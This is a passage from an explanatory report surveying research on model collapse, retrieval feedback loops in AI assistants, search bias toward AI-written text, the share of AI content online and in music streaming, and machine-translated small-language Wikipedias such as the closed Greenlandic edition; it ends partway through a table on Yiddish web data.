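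The main test in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained the model on the articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. Models trained only on generated text lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

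The software in this test looked for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and this removes unusual wording before the next model trains on the output. The perplexity score also averages over ordinary Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable events often matter to marginalised groups, but they didn't check whether any group's meanings had disappeared.

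*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways the tail of rare items can shrink. One, tail cutting, removes every item beyond a certain rank. This happens when a chatbot chooses only from the most likely words, and a limited sample has the same effect. If the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to *i*^−β, a sample of *T* items contains roughly the *T*^(1/β) most common ones. With β at 1.5, a sample of a million items contains roughly the 10,000 most common ones, and a sample ten times as large raises that only to about 46,000.

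Tail narrowing keeps every item but makes the rare ones rarer. For instance, a developer can narrow the tail by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, so lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as raising *g* from 1 to 2. Unlike cutting, narrowing leaves a few examples of the rare meaning for the next model to learn from.

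Dohmatob and colleagues predicted that training on more text that had lost its rarest items would eventually stop improving a model, since the extra text only repeats the items that survived. They confirmed this with a version of Llama 2, which is much larger than OPT-125m, and with a small model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When trained on generated examples, the small model failed to master some of the divisors that it learned from clean data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports the same limit in medicine, where increasing the volume of synthetic clinical notes and chest X-rays up to fivefold over four rounds gave minimal protection.

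In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, a small share of clean data is enough for improvement to resume, but the wait before it does is inversely proportional to that share, so it is ten times as long with 1% clean data as with 10%. The recovery is clearest where each question has one right answer and weaker where several are possible, as with "a wedding".

### Adding to human data instead of replacing it

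Developers normally keep their human-written data when new text appears. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two kinds of model chain, one in which each model's output replaced the earlier data and one in which it was added to that data.

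In one study, researchers trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, then trained new models on stories the earlier models generated. When each round's generated stories replaced the previous training data, the models' error on held-out stories rose every round. When the generated stories were added to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. In another comparison, generated stories replaced the originals, but the training set grew as fast as the accumulating one. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit came from keeping the originals and not just from having more text.

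In a simple mathematical model, each round of training adds some error. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount, so the total keeps growing. If new data are added to the old, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error.

| Data for each new model | Added error after 10 rounds | Added error after 100 rounds |
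|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The result counters the prediction that models must degrade until they are useless. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends this result, proving that under standard assumptions accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. The paper also gives artificial examples in which those assumptions don't hold and models collapse almost at once.

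Rare meanings can disappear while average error stays low, because they contribute so little to the average. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on photographs of faces, for example, image models trained on accumulating data still drew faces that varied in major ways, such as gender, but apparently no longer drew glasses and accessories. These models were of a simple type, however, and their error rose slowly even with accumulation. The language test can't settle the question either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written its "original" children's stories, so they already lacked the rare features of human writing.

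*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) counted rare words directly. It used a simple model that chose each word based on the two before it. One set of tests used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and another used *Moby-Dick*. The table shows the share of the original rare words still in the training data after twelve rounds.

| Data for each new model | Darwin | *Moby-Dick* |
|---|---|---|
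| Model output only | 20% | 18% |
| Model output with 10% fresh human text | 49% | 47% |
| Model output with 30% fresh human text | 75% | 73% |
| Model output with 50% fresh human text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier data, including the original text | 100% | 100% |

For this kind of model, chance accounts for nearly all the loss. A calculation of losses by chance, like the one for the meaning with a 0.1% share, predicted the values in the first four rows to within one percentage point.

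The last row is almost true by definition, because the original text never leaves the collection. But a model may hardly ever use an interpretation that is still in its data. Suppose the invented minority interpretation starts with a 20% share, *g* is 1.5 again, and each round adds as much model output as there was original text, with no new human text. After ten rounds, the original examples are one part in eleven of the data. The interpretation has fallen to 5.6% of the data, and the next model gives it in 1.4% of its answers, compared with 11.1% for the first model. If each round had replaced the data instead, the third model would already have been below 1%. Accumulation keeps the interpretation in the data, but it doesn't stop the default from becoming more lopsided. To stop that, a developer would have to give the human examples more weight.

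### Filters that mistake the rare for the wrong

Developers also filter generated text before training on it, and some filters speed up the loss. Le used the Darwin model to generate twice as much text as necessary and kept the half that a separate model, trained on human text, scored as most plausible. After twelve rounds, 2% of the rare words remained, compared with 20% when he kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words retained 56% of them, but it also kept so many errors that the models predicted human text worse than they did with no filter.

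*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for organisations that can't pool their data, such as hospitals. Each hospital would judge synthetic records against its own patients and throw out valid records of conditions it rarely sees. The loss was smaller when the researchers combined reference information from several organisations without sharing the raw data.

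By that standard, an unfamiliar custom looks much like a mistake. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a well-known collection of web text. Its creators discarded any sample that contained one of about 400 offensive words, which also removed writing in which marginalised groups had reclaimed those words.

### From models to people

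Unlike models, people can look for what is missing. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates whether they would do so when AI makes the common answer easier to get. The simulation has five main assumptions.

1. Everything there is to know forms a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.
2. In each round, 25 people choose between a sample from the whole curve, a cheaper AI sample, and no sample. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which is a little over half of the curve.
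3. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 samples.
4. People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth. They judge from earlier results which source is worth its price.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, takes public knowledge to be all there is, and searches within those limits.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones. A 20% discount on AI samples raised it to 0.22, the basis for the paper's headline result that public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth. A 50% discount raised it to 0.40, which Peterson reports as 3.2 times further, although dividing the rounded distances gives about 4.4.

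This result depends on more than the size of the discount. If the AI samples reach two standard deviations from the centre, the effect is minimal. If people learn quickly which source is more valuable, they go back to full samples and offset much of the discount's effect. Without new generations, the tails of public knowledge get thinner, but the problem doesn't grow over time. The progressive collapse therefore depends on newcomers who mistake the narrowed range for the full one. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, a minority interpretation survived if people kept their practice and faded if they copied what they saw.

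Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor and didn't fit it to any data, so the 2.3 figure is not a forecast. The public in the model also forgets a good deal. If all 25 people take a sample in every round, the public remembers only the last four rounds, with no libraries or grandparents to preserve older knowledge. People in the model also look for rare knowledge only because they benefit from correcting what the public believes, which isn't why a family makes canjeero for breakfast.

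Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, someone who works out what to do in their own situation also adds a little to what the community knows. AI agents that give personal recommendations remove the reason to make that effort, so the shared stock of knowledge can shrink, possibly to nothing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the economists did not measure. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. This second objection is weaker for customs than for science, because an AI system can't work out how a particular village celebrates a wedding unless somebody there records it.

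### A mix of different models

A meaning lost from one model may survive in another. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested this by dividing a fixed set of Wikipedia articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it among them again as training data for the next round.

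A single model trained on all the data did best at first, but it soon deteriorated. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did better than one, two or sixteen, and the best number of models rose over the rounds. With a model almost three times as large, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original articles in every round reduced the differences but did not change the pattern.

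Hodel and West suggest two reasons why a mix of models slows the decline. Text from a different model can teach a model something it doesn't know, and a model that gets a smaller share of poor data suffers less from it. They measured success by average perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the experiment shows that a mix slows the general decline, but not that rare meanings survive longer.

Commercial models are also not independent enough for this remedy. Parikh found more variety between models than within them, but even the models that avoided the most common word often used the same alternative. If ten assistants all return bacon and eggs, using all ten protects canjeero, a Somali flatbread, no better than using one. A model trained on Somali material might protect it, and Hodel and West propose subsidies for systems that use less common data and serve minority communities.

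### Which forms go first

Chance alone would remove the rarest items first. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for a more specific order, based on experiments in which people learn a small artificial language from one another in a chain. As the language is passed on, it becomes more regular and easier to learn, but it also loses distinctions unless people have to communicate with it.

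Guo and colleagues ran a similar chain with two mid-sized models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds, and the researchers trained a new copy of the original model on each round's passages. They tracked 50 English sentence constructions.

| Kind of construction | Examples | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on context or emphasis | Rhetorical questions; "It was Asha who cooked" | 4.2 rounds |
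| In between | Passives, comparatives | 6.1 rounds |
| Basic sentence patterns | "Asha cooked rice" | 8.7 rounds |

Exceptions also gave way to rules. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third round, while the much more common "went" held out.

Rarity still explains much of this order. The correlation between how common a construction was and how long it survived was 0.73, and the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The study tracked grammar, and nobody has yet run the same test on customs or symbols. Cultural meanings that depend on knowing the situation, such as the joke in a São Paulo carnival costume, might also disappear early.

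Filtering helped when it tested whether a passage was useful to a reader. Guo and colleagues kept the 70% of passages that did best when another model answered questions about them, checked them for contradictions and summarised them. Irregular verbs then declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. Keeping these passages also preserved the systematic match between form and meaning, which keeping a random 70% did not. This is a better principle than choosing text that resembles other text, but it can miss omissions, since a clear and consistent account of Diwali that never mentions Lakshmi would pass all three tests.

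### Who pays for fresh knowledge

Every effective remedy for model collapse needs information from outside the chain of models, and most of it comes from people. Le asks why people would keep supplying it when they could ask a model instead. He borrows Alan Rogers's 1988 argument about culture, which holds that copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning firsthand, and keeps spreading until those who copy do no better than those who learn.

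In Le's version, a correct answer is worth 1. People who find out for themselves are always right but pay a cost *c*, so they end up with 1 − *c*. People who ask the model pay nothing and are right with probability *a*, the model's accuracy. If *a* is higher than 1 − *c*, more people ask, the training data fill up with copied answers, and accuracy falls. If it is lower, more people go back to finding out. The two balance at

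*a* = 1 − *c*

With a cost of 0.3, the model ends up right 70% of the time, and people on average gain exactly as much as they would have without it.

Le also works out how much original effort this balance needs. If a share *u* of facts changes between one model and the next and copying is otherwise perfect, the share of training text from people who found out for themselves must be

*f* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*))

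With 5% of facts changing and a cost of 0.3, about 12% of people have to find out facts for themselves. That share rises to about 18% when models write 30% of the text directly, and to 31% when they write 60%. Some effort is necessary even if no facts change, because copying loses rare facts by chance.

There are two ways to resolve the paradox. If people can check an answer in a way that takes only 0.05 off their gain, and look further only when the answer is wrong, the average gain rises from 0.70 to 0.93. And if finding out is harder for some people than for others, those who would find it hardest gain from the model, while those who find it easy keep supplying the knowledge and gain nothing. The second case is closer to that of a minority interpretation. A Somali cook already knows what canjeero is but has to spend time writing down the recipe and photographing the result, and most of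 the benefit goes to strangers.

Le tested the balance only in simulations. Each question in his model has one correct answer, whereas bacon and canjeero are both correct answers to a question about breakfast. A mistaken answer in his model also eventually harms the person who relied on it, which gives people a reason to check. Someone who asks about breakfast and gets bacon and eggs as the answer may never be harmed by not having heard of canjeero.

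Customs change, though, and copied data can preserve a version that people have abandoned. Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people who kept moving between cities. In the most extreme setting, 40% moved in each round and 30% of the training text was up to date. Models that carried on from their predecessors then named a former city for 21% of the people. A chain trained only on current text did so for at most 3%. An archive of human writing from before chatbots would preserve old meanings, but it would have the same weakness because it contains none that arose later.

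### How close the experiments come to actual training

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) weighed earlier studies by how well their conditions matched real training. It found eight definitions of collapse in use and concluded that several of the most alarming scenarios are easy to avoid. The experiments differ greatly from real training in scale and method. OPT-125m has 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Hodel and West estimate that today's leading models probably have trillions, and that they are trained on perhaps a million times as much text as the Wikipedia collection in these experiments. Companies also keep their old data, and the web is still far from entirely machine-written.

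The models' earlier training also helps preserve rare words. When Le repeated his test with OPT-125m, starting each round from the same pretrained model, 59% of rare words remained after ten rounds without fresh text. Losses by chance alone would have left 33%. The model could supply words from its original training that had dropped out of the data.

Some current training practices increase the risk that less common interpretations will be lost. Developers now deliberately train models on other models' output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that small models taught by larger ones often fail on rare knowledge, and that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. But the outcome depends on the method, since one of the most unconventional models in Parikh's census also had machine-written reasoning in its training lineage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*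 (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. However, studies that find this often count slower improvement as collapse, and a model can improve more slowly without losing any particular meaning.

Jarvis and colleagues accept that collapse may be remote where human text is plentiful. They argue that communities with little text will be affected first, since machine text can outnumber theirs sooner and they are least able to collect more. This follows from the sampling calculation, in which what survives depends on the number of copies. However, their own experiments are only preliminary, and none of the studies here followed a cultural meaning through successive versions of a commercial model.

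It may also become harder to tell which data are fresh. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. AI-text detectors would classify the article as human-written, and even a careful developer who added it to the human-written part of the collection would be adding the model's own list.

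## Models that read their own output without retraining

Generated pages can affect a model's answers before any developer trains a new model on them. An assistant that searches the web may find an article somebody made from one of its earlier answers and pass the contents on to the next user. Retrieval, which means fetching documents for a model to use as it answers, leaves the model itself unchanged, so any variety lost from the answers should return once the generated pages are gone. Experiments published in 2026, first with pictures and then with web pages, suggest that the loss can be very fast.

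### From picture to caption and back

Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a model that captions images, then used each caption as the prompt for the next picture. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, describes one run that began with a prime minister studying strategy papers and trying to win support for a fragile peace deal as military action loomed, and ended with an empty formal room. Other starting prompts varied, but the loops still arrived at a narrow set of familiar scenes, such as cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. Allowing the models more randomness did not prevent this.

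Only the latest caption passes from one picture to the next, which helps to explain the result. A picture of a prime minister can't show a peace deal, so the caption is unlikely to mention one. If a later caption describes the grand office but not the worried man, the next prompt no longer includes him. The generator fills in whatever the caption leaves out with its defaults, and the next caption records them as if somebody had asked for them. For example, a hypothetical picture of a Somali wedding with the caption "a wedding" might lead to a white dress in the next picture.

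The experiment supports Elgammal's point that homogenisation can begin without any retraining. He also draws the broader conclusion that cultural stagnation is already happening, but the experiment can't show this because the loop included no people to reject a dull picture or start again with their own idea.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, another 2026 study, found that a similar loop also settled quickly. From the second round onwards, most pictures had a similarity score above 0.75 with the picture before them. This shows only that each run had nearly stopped changing. The set as a whole would stay varied if runs with different starting points stopped in different places. Hintze and colleagues' result is more worrying because different starting points led to the same few scenes.

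### Retelling by models and by people

People also leave things out when they describe a picture, as Elgammal points out, so part of the convergence may come from switching between pictures and words. Research on human culture has found that stories and customs sometimes drift from different starting points towards the same form, called an attractor. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies the idea to chains of language models that pass a text along. It estimates where each chain would settle and how strong the pull is, on a scale from 0 (no pull) to 1 (a perfect attractor). Estimates from the first 10 retellings agreed well with the texts after 50.

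In an invented example, a text's emotional intensity runs from 0 to 100, the attractor is at 30, and each retelling halves the distance to it. A text that starts at 90 moves to 60, 45 and then 37.5, while one that starts at 10 moves to 20, 25 and then 27.5. After three retellings, the gap between them has shrunk from 80 points to 10.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, report this kind of convergence in chains of AI systems. Texts that differed in certainty, emotion and balance all moved towards moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure. But *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that not every chain settles. When models repeatedly rephrased a text with some randomness, some chains kept drifting while others fell into short cycles. Repeatedly translating a text into French and back soon produced nearly the same English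 each time.

To measure how much of the loss is due to AI, researchers would have to give people and models the same material to pass on. Even if both lost the same amount of detail, the effects on culture could differ. Somali and Norwegian storytellers would presumably fill gaps with details familiar in their own cultures, whereas a single model might fill them the same way for both groups.

### The best Twitch streamers

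In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith simulated a loop closer to how people use AI assistants. Both work at Graphite, a search marketing agency, so they have a commercial interest in what AI systems cite. They have published their raw data.

One of their questions was about Twitch, a live video website: "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" They gave GPT-5.2 the text of six web pages and asked it the question ten times. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the six pages with that article, and asked the question ten more times.

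By the fifth round, all ten answers named the same streamers. xQc was in every answer, while Ninja, who had appeared often at first, was in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers remained each time, so chance played a large part.

Chance matters more here than in model collapse because the model reads so few documents. If ten articles are each based on a separate answer, there is an 11% chance that all of them leave out an item that appears in a fifth of answers. The chance is 35% for an item that appears in a tenth of answers, and 90% for an item that appears in one in a hundred.

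The answers also exaggerated what was common in the pages. With ten pages to read, the models generally mentioned a name in more answers than there were pages containing it. The number of answers mentioning a name levelled off once about five pages contained it, so a name in half the pages appeared in roughly as many answers as a name in all of them.

### Three ways to return the articles

Druck and Smith ran three versions of the simulation, with ten answers in every round.

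- In Replace All, ten answers became ten articles, and these replaced everything the model had read in the previous round.
- In Replace One, a single article replaced one of the original pages in each round, as in the Twitch example.
- In Search, each new article joined a growing pool that still contained the original pages. Search software chose the ten most relevant passages from the pool for the model to read.

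The search version is the most realistic, because a generated article has to compete for a place in the results. The researchers tested two types of question. Comparison questions ask for a list of names, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and a set of ten answers counts as collapsed if all ten contain the same names. For other open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the answers count as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judges all ten pairs in a sample to be paraphrases. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version used in ChatGPT at the time.

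| Version | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | Other open questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, 10 rounds | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One, 20 rounds | 88% | 95% |
| Search, 30 rounds | 77% | 75% |

Before any generated article was added, 2% to 3% of the comparison questions and 21% to 32% of the others met the definition, so the change was clearer for the comparison questions.

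Across all the experiments, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% of 1,528 runs ended in collapse, compared with about 8% at the start. In a control without generated articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling, so asking the same question for many rounds is not enough to cause collapse.

After a generated article replaced just one original page, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed. Replacing every page raised this only to 28.7%.

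Names that appeared in few of the first answers dropped out most often, but even names that appeared in all ten disappeared about 7% to 10% of the time. In a run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from every answer to none. Questions whose first answers contained more names were less likely to collapse. This may be partly because of how collapse is defined, since ten long lists are less likely to match exactly than ten short ones.

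None of this directly tests cultural meanings. Leaving out an interpretation can change what a reader thinks a wedding is, not just shorten a list as leaving out a streamer does. The simulations also left out the new pages that people would keep adding to the real web, which could bring lost items back. They show that the loop can occur if an assistant keeps finding articles based on its own answers, but not how often that happens.

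### Why one article counts for so much

In the second round of Replace One, the model's own article competed with the original pages, and the model cited it 38.9% of the time. It cited original pages that a detector classified as AI-written 9.4% of the time and human-written ones 7.4% of the time, so AI authorship alone gave a page little advantage. About 40% of the original pages were already AI-written, yet only about 3% of the comparison questions had collapsed at the start.

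The model's own articles were also better suited to the task. GPT-5.2 rated them higher for relevance and organisation, and especially for answering the question directly. To allow for this, Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks on all three. The model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own work, but can't tell whether this is because of its style or its content.

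*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the part about style. It reports that experiments on whether models favour text by other models show no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. Another explanation is that the article contains the answer the model would have reached from the same pages. If so, an article by a different model with the same list might be just as influential. That would widen the problem, because people could feed one company's assistant answers from another's. Druck and Smith suggest that it would help to test a model with an article that gives a different answer, and with one that another model wrote.

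### Do search systems favour AI text?

An assistant can cite only the articles that its search software finds. Several earlier studies reported that such software ranks AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Two studies from 2026 trace this to how developers train the software.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 search models on 14 collections that paired human passages with AI versions. The five models trained mainly on examples of questions and relevant passages favoured the AI versions in nearly every test, while the other eight had mixed preferences. When the researchers trained three of those eight on such examples, all three shifted towards AI text.

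Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found the same shift. In one test, they used a search model called Contriever on scientific claims. Before this training, Contriever ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 28% of the claims and a relevant AI-generated version first for 23%. Afterwards, the figures were 24% and 31%.

The reason is less certain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the passages in the training examples happen to resemble AI text, for instance because their wording is more predictable, so the software learns to treat these features as signs of relevance. But predictability had only a tiny correlation with the rankings in their own data, at most 0.033, and Xion and Nejdl found that it was barely better than chance at identifying relevant passages. If training causes the preference, developers can reduce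 it, as Huang and colleagues did both by balancing the training examples and by adjusting a model after training.

A preference for AI text is harmful when the version that ranks higher has left out an interpretation. For example, an AI version of a passage about Diwali might rank first but omit Lakshmi. If it still mentions her, readers lose little.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the search company NAVER tested what happens as AI articles accumulate. They collected ten web pages through Google for each of 1,000 questions, then added 20 AI articles per question, one at a time. Two programs ranked the pages. One compared the words in the question and the page, and the other was a language model.

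| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, word matching | AI share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, word matching | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

AI articles took more than their share of the top places, but the answers stayed about as accurate. A company that monitored only accuracy would not notice that nearly all the evidence now came from one model. Accuracy would be an even poorer warning for a question about breakfast, which has several right answers.

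The AI articles had advantages besides their origin. The researchers had told the model to write like a specialist in search rankings and to include distinctive keywords from the original pages. The model also combined information from several of those pages, and its articles contained the correct answer more often than the originals (67% compared with 52%). In a second test, the AI articles were deliberately misleading and did not draw on the originals. They made up 67% of the pages but only 19% of the top ten when ranked by word matching, and almost none when ranked by the language model. So neither program favoured AI text as such, and the ranking of AI text depends a lot on how it is produced.

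### How much is published and how much is seen

Estimates of AI text on the web vary widely because they count different things. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers new English articles. It used three detectors on 55,400 articles and found that about half of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI. The share had stayed near that level for five quarters.

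Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages of every age in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues' 24% estimate covers pages in all languages and, unlike Pew's figure, allows for detection errors. They also found that the share has been rising faster since early 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau, since the AI-written share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles holds steady at half.

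These figures describe supply, whether or not anybody reads the pages. The gap between supply and use is clearest in music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but that they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that somebody had inflated the count to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI-generated tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

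Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI tracks' low share of listening to the company's policy of keeping them out of its recommendations and edited playlists. The policy probably helps, but the figures don't show how much. Each day's new tracks compete with decades of older music, so they would attract a small share of listening even if Deezer promoted them. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded on the same days. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to emphasise the benefits of detection.

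AI-generated music can reach many people even with a small share of streams. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey across eight countries, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none. A single track in a large collection is enough to be counted, but the gap between these figures suggests that many people don't know when they are listening to AI music.

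There is no equally good measure of how many people read AI-generated articles. Graphite suspects that they get less traffic than human-written ones but has not measured it. AI assistants also use these articles as sources, so they can spread the content of an article that few people open. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the sources the assistants cited, a detector classified about 16% as AI-generated.

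Druck and Smith found a much higher share for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions compared products, businesses and other names, the topics marketers have most reason to publish on. For the other open questions, the June figure was 27.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with Graphite's other statement that AI articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. The counts include everything that looks AI-written, and nobody knows how many of the pages began as an answer from the assistant that later cited them.

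### Keeping the loop open to other sources

Deezer's policy intervenes between publication and audience, and a search service could try the same with text. Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-written pages, removing near-duplicates from the results, or instructing the model to give more varied answers, but they did not test any of these. Filtering would have to be very thorough because a single article was enough to make many answers collapse, but detectors are less reliable when a person has edited the text. Removing duplicates helps only if the web contains other relevant pages to replace them.

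Because the assistant relies on a few pages, a community could also influence its answers by publishing a page of its own. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the original pages that scored highest for relevance, organisation and directness were cited more often than original pages in general. A clear article by a Somali cook that answers the question "What do people eat for breakfast?" might therefore bring canjeero into an assistant's answers without retraining. Nobody has tested this, and the article would still need to appear in search results for people who have never heard of the dish.

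## Machine-translated Wikipedias in small languages

A faulty Wikipedia page does more damage in a language that has few good ones. In September 2025 the Language Committee of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Wikipedia, agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible, and translation software had often produced nonsense. Commentators feared a "doom loop", in which developers train new translation tools on faulty articles and people use those tools to write more of them. There is good evidence that developers train tools on such articles, but it is still an inference that people then use those tools to write more.

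### The Greenlandic edition

Roughly 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the language's Wikipedia in two decades, according to the committee's decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. People who did not speak the language had written much of it with translation software, according to a 2025 MIT Technology Review report described in Eurac Research's *Greenland*. The machine-translated text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate.

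The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. The generic dumpling drawn for "banku" likewise looked like banku only to outsiders. The edition's only active administrator, presumably Wehr, had academic expertise in Greenlandic and had been deleting the nonsense.

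The committee gave several reasons for the closure on 12 September: the risk of harm to the language, the lack of real users, and a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It didn't say how many articles were faulty. It decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, a site where volunteers prepare new editions, but its announcement set no date for locking the old edition. Closure is rare, and in March 2026 Wikipedia listed 16 of its 361 editions as closed.

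Closing an edition interrupts the loop at publication because nobody can add more nonsense. But it doesn't remove the copies developers have already collected, and it leaves Greenlandic speakers without an active encyclopedia in their language.

Larger editions can police translations instead. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how editors dealt with OKA, an organisation that offers translators $397 a month for up to 40 hours of work a week. OKA expects each translator to produce 5 to 20 articles a week with the help of machine translation. Under the editors' new rule, a translator who receives four warnings in six months for content that fails verification will lose access after the next case. Editors may then delete the translator's work unless somebody reliable takes responsibility for it. The rule requires enough editors to check the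 articles, and the Greenlandic edition had only one.

### How far the problem extends

For *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues cleaned every non-English edition with filters that developers normally use on messy web pages. The filters removed text in the wrong alphabet and duplicate or near-duplicate articles. Filtering discarded 29% of the articles but only 12% of the text, because many of the discarded articles were very short.

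The edition in Yorùbá, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles when exact copies were removed. Many of these copies consisted of a single word meaning "Reference". The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles, most of which were created automatically by bots.

Even among the languages with the least data, 113 had editions in the best of the study's four quality tiers, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. Their reading is generous, because the filters detect repetition and wrong alphabets but not bad grammar. Greenlandic uses Latin letters, so a page of Greenlandic nonsense with no repeated text could pass both tests.

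*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how different Wikipedia editions present the same subjects. Of the 106 Swahili articles it covers, 44 (42%) came from Wikipedia's translation tool or apparently from bots, compared with 15% of the Hindi articles. These figures don't measure quality, since a Swahili speaker may have corrected a translation before publishing it.

A translated article can be grammatical and still replace a local view of a subject with the view of the edition it came from. But in this study, excluding the flagged articles hardly changed the average measure of how differently editions treat religion, which moved from 0.034 to 0.032. Translation therefore doesn't seem to have had much effect on the overall difference, although an average across many languages could hide a larger effect in Swahili.

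Machine translation is also common outside Wikipedia. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web pages widely used to train language models. They looked for web addresses of automatically generated versions of the same site in many languages, ran language-identification software, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand.

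| Pages labelled as Yiddish | Share |
|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 42.2% |
| Apparently machine-translated | 29.8% |
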